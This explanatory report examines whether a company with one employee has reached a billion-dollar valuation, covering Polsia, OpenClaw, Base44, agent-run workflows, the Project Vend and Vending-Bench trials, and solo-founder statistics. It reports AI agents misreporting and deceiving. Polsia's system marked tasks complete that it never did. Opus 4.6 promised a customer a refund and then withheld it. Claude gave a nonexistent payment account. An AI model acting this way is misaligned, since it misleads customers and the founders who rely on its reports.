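Polsia seems to have come closest to being a billion-dollar company with one employee. Ben Broca, whom some sources call Ben Cera, launched it in December 2025, and in May 2026 investors put in $30 million at a $250 million valuation. Schneider (2026), in *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn*, found no higher valuation for a company run by one person. Chowdhry reports in *Polsia* that Broca announced the round with the words "one human" and "zero employees", so he evidently doesn't count himself as an employee.

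Polsia's sales were then approaching $10 million a year, so the investors valued it at about 25 times annual revenue. At that generous multiple, it would need $40 million a year in revenue to be worth $1 billion. In July, a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in The Currency as *The rise of million dollar companies with just one employee*, reported that Polsia was on track for $10 million in revenue in 2026 and had 10,000 paying customers. Polsia meets the loose headcount test but not the financial test under any of the three readings. As of 5 December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of a higher valuation.

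### OpenClaw and an unnamed billion-dollar sale

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can send emails, book flights and manage a calendar from the user's own computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built it as a side project in November 2025. *OpenAI called the One Person Company and three founders proved it* (Griffin, 2026) says that OpenAI acquired OpenClaw three months later, a common claim.

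OpenClaw doesn't fulfil the prediction under any reading, because OpenAI hired Steinberger and nobody bought or valued a company. Altman announced on 15 February that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's support, as quoted in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). TechYes' *Openclaw founder peter steinberger joins openai* reports that the terms, including Steinberger's pay, weren't public. A pay package wouldn't be a valuation anyway, because it pays for a person's future work. Steinberger also wasn't entirely alone by then. Lessin, Drew and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder* that OpenAI was also discussing jobs for a handful of people who helped maintain the software.

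The Founder Institute, which runs programmes for new founders, says that "earlier this year" someone bought a product built largely by one person "in a billion-dollar deal". Its article doesn't name the product or buyer or give a price, so the claim is useless as evidence. The article ends with an advertisement for a ten-week course on building a "solo unicorn". The claim may refer to OpenClaw, because it resembles the inaccurate version of that story, but this is a guess.

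In another article, the Founder Institute (2026) says that the first solo unicorns are "stepping into the light" but again names none. It defines a solo unicorn as a start-up "on a path to" a billion-dollar valuation, which almost any ambitious founder could claim about their own start-up.

### Base44

Base44 lets people without technical skills make software by describing what they want to a chatbot. Maor Shlomo, who had previously built a data company of more than 100 people, started it alone and took no outside investment. In June 2025 he sold it to the website-building company Wix. Globes' *Wix acquires Israeli vibe coding co Base44* gives the price as $80 million, plus further payments in 2029 if the business meets certain milestones.

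Shlomo had employees by the time he sold Base44. Globes reports six, all hired the month before, while *Wix acquires AI coding startup Base44 for $80M* (Çelebi, 2025) reports eight. Either figure disqualifies Base44 under all three readings, as does its price, which was less than a tenth of the required amount. The sale is still impressive for one founder and six months' work, and it shows how quickly a solo founder may start hiring.

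### The companies Amodei may have meant, and newer claimants

Amodei did not name his examples in May 2026, and they remain unidentified. Medvi may be one of his two-person billion-dollar companies, since it had two employees and had been in the news a month earlier, but nobody had valued it at a billion dollars. Polsia is a plausible match for his one person "worth several hundred million", but its $250 million round became public after he spoke, so he would have needed to hear of it privately.

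Most new stories about one-employee companies between August and early December 2026 involved much smaller sums. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes Claire Vo, whose product ChatPRD helps product managers write specifications and plan projects. ChatPRD has more than 100,000 users, and Vo says she is its only full-time human employee, but the article gives no valuation. Christopher Horne's September post *The one-person unicorn* describes Leave, which he says he built in two days. Leave had a waiting list but no stated valuation, and it was one person "for now".

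The image generator Midjourney often comes up too. Emerging Europe's *Party of one* calls it the nearest thing so far to a winner of Altman's bet. But when Every considered it in 2024, it had annual revenue of over $200 million and fewer than 100 employees, which was still far too many to qualify.

### How agents replace staff

Shlomo's early months at Base44 are a well-documented example of one person using agents in place of a team. Nolan (2026) reports in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* that Shlomo first tracked how he spent his time, then built automations to save time. One agent read users' feedback and suggested new features. Another looked for parts of the site that were awkward to use, and others wrote and ran tests. A start-up would usually split this work between a product manager, a tester and a developer.

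For marketing, Shlomo built a program that detected changes in his code and turned them into posts about new features. It also made charts from his revenue data and published something every day. He needed some time to make the posts sound like him.

Shlomo built a customer support bot but shut it down after two weeks, because he found he needed to read the complaints himself to know what was happening in the product. Broca delegates more of this work to AI, which answers his emails, handles customers' requests, signs up subscribers and grants refunds. GTMnow, a newsletter about selling software, notes that customers can still phone him directly.

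Founders have said less about bookkeeping. The International Business Times article mentions agents that monitor a company's finances. Vo has nine agents with separate jobs, including one that answers sales enquiries and another that manages her calendar. An agent with access to a bank account and a folder of invoices can match payments to bills, sort expenses and flag discrepancies, but the founder still has to approve the accounts.

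Polsia sells this whole arrangement as a product. Schneider explains that when a customer describes a business idea, Polsia sets up a web server, a database, an email address, and payment and advertising accounts. Its agents then build the website, run the ads and answer customers. True Ventures, a Polsia investor, describes a nightly cycle in which the system assesses the business, decides what to do, does it and reports back.

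Broca also used Polsia to raise the $30 million. Its agent picked suitable investors, wrote to them, read their replies, arranged calls and answered their questions about the company. Broca joined the final conversations. This is good evidence that an agent can do much of a fundraising team's work. However, these investors were unusually willing to deal with an agent because they were deciding whether to invest in one.

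### What people still have to do

The founder remains legally responsible for what the agents do. Nobody can sue an agent or fine it, and an investor still needs a person to sign the contract. Without an in-house lawyer or finance manager, the founder is also the only person who can catch a mistake before it becomes a legal problem.

According to Nolan's article, the hardest businesses for a solo founder are those with complicated regulation, physical supply chains or sales to large companies, because these need human judgement at many points. Consumer software needs human judgement at fewer points. Medvi got around the problem by paying other firms to handle the regulated work, which is allowed under the loose reading of the prediction but not under the other two.

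Checking the agents' work is a problem in every industry. In 2025 J.P. Eggers, a professor at New York University, ran an experiment with Microsoft in which business students tried to build start-ups using AI agents. The agents did individual tasks well and sped up brainstorming, but the students lacked the specialist knowledge to judge the results. Eggers said they were "taking it on faith" that the work was good. According to Schneider, Polsia's system marked some customers' tasks as complete when it had never carried them out. Polsia has since released fixes.

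Kuo Zhang, who runs Alibaba.com, argues in *Alibaba.com President* (2026) that agents will soon negotiate with suppliers and handle customs and payments, giving one person the reach of a huge company. He promotes Alibaba.com's own agent in the article, but still leaves direction and quality control to the human.

### Trials of agents running a business

Anthropic's Project Vend tested whether an agent could run a very simple business. For about a month in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, while people from the testing company Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, ignored an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account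 that didn't exist.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, which used newer models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and another agent acting as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But staff could still talk the agents into bad ideas. Claude was ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures. It also proposed paying a security guard $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom lost more than $1,000 after journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation.

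Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench. In its second edition, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year, dealing with suppliers who may overcharge or deliver late. The score is the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead in February 2026 with about $8,000, up from about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Much stronger models have come out since Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 earned some of its money dishonestly. It told a customer that a refund was coming and then decided not to send it. In a real company, the founder would have to deal with the consequences.

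These trials used older models, and running a vending machine is very different from running a software company. Newer agents may do much better, but a founder working alone would still have to find and fix the agents' mistakes. Asking a second copy of the same model to check the work may not help much, because language models tend to favour their own output.

### More solo founders, but few large companies

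Solo founding has grown quickly. According to Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups, 23.7% of new companies in 2019 had a single founder, and over 36% did in the first half of 2025. Java Architecture Stack's *One‑Person Companies in the AI Era* repeats these figures. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that solo founders accounted for 63% of the corporations formed through Stripe Atlas, a service for setting up companies, in the first part of the second quarter of 2026. Carta and Stripe Atlas have different customers, so the share hasn't necessarily jumped from 36% to 63% in a year.

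Both figures count founders at the start of a company's life, so a solo founder who hires 50 people the following month is still included. So are companies that never sell anything. Carey reports that the median solo start-up's revenue in its first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19%. Those top founders made 61 times as much as the median founder, up from 34 times four years ago.

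The best solo founders are pulling away from the rest, which helps Amodei's case a little because a one-employee billion-dollar company would be an extreme outlier. Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, citing Stripe's analysis, says that thousands of people running businesses alone now take in over $1 million a year. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number taking in over $10 million nearly tripled. But a business with $10 million in sales, valued at ten times revenue, would be worth $100 million, a tenth of what the prediction requires.

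It isn't clear how much of this growth comes from AI. Stripe Economics' *The Age of the Solopreneur* reports early signs that AI is filling gaps in founders' skills that once forced them to hire. But Eggers told Nolan that young companies have been getting smaller for about 20 years. One-year-old companies used to have seven to nine people, and two or three years ago they had three or four. Cloud computing and freelancers explain part of that decline, and most of it happened before AI agents existed.

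### Whether success forces a founder to hire

A founder who could build a billion-dollar company alone might still choose to hire people, because each hire becomes easier to justify as the company grows. During Base44's early months, Shlomo set an alarm every two or three hours at night to check that his servers were running. Once, he caught a failure within ten minutes that would otherwise have lasted six hours. For a company with sales of $1.5 million a year, six hours offline costs about $1,000 in lost revenue, so paying someone to watch the servers makes little sense. At $50 million a year, the same failure costs about $34,000, and preventing six of them would cover an engineer's $200,000 salary.

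A growing company may also need skills its founder lacks. Shlomo told Nolan that he was "a product person" and sold Base44 partly because it needed Wix's experience in consumer marketing. Other founders don't want to run a large company. Steinberger could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but said, "What I want is to change the world, not build a large company". If promising solo founders tend to hire, sell or take a job long before their companies are worth $1 billion, there may be no one-employee billion-dollar company even when the technology would allow one.

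The reply is that agents keep getting better at the jobs founders hire for. An agent can monitor servers all night, and may soon be able to repair them too. Nolan reports that some small start-ups spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on AI, which can rival the salaries they save. But a founder can cut that spending in a slow month more easily than dismiss staff, and doesn't have to give agents shares in the company.

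Staff also take time to manage. Fortune (2026) interviewed two founders who make about $1 million a month with 13 employees and say that two and a half years earlier they would have needed over 100. They had raised $750,000 and preferred not to spend it. But cutting a team from 100 to 13 may be much easier than cutting it from 13 to one, because the remaining people probably do the work that AI does worst.

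Broca has stronger reasons than most founders to work alone. He ran an earlier company with a co-founder, and it failed after two years in which, according to Schneider, every decision needed agreement. Working alone also helps him advertise a product marketed as a replacement for staff. He told Garfinkle that he had first thought of himself as alone "for now", but that people's amazement had turned working alone into "an odd performance" to see how far he could go.

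Investors could also, in principle, value a company at $1 billion while it is still small enough for one person to run. They valued Polsia at $250 million when its sales were under $10 million a year. The prediction would come true even if the founder then hired as many people as the business needed.
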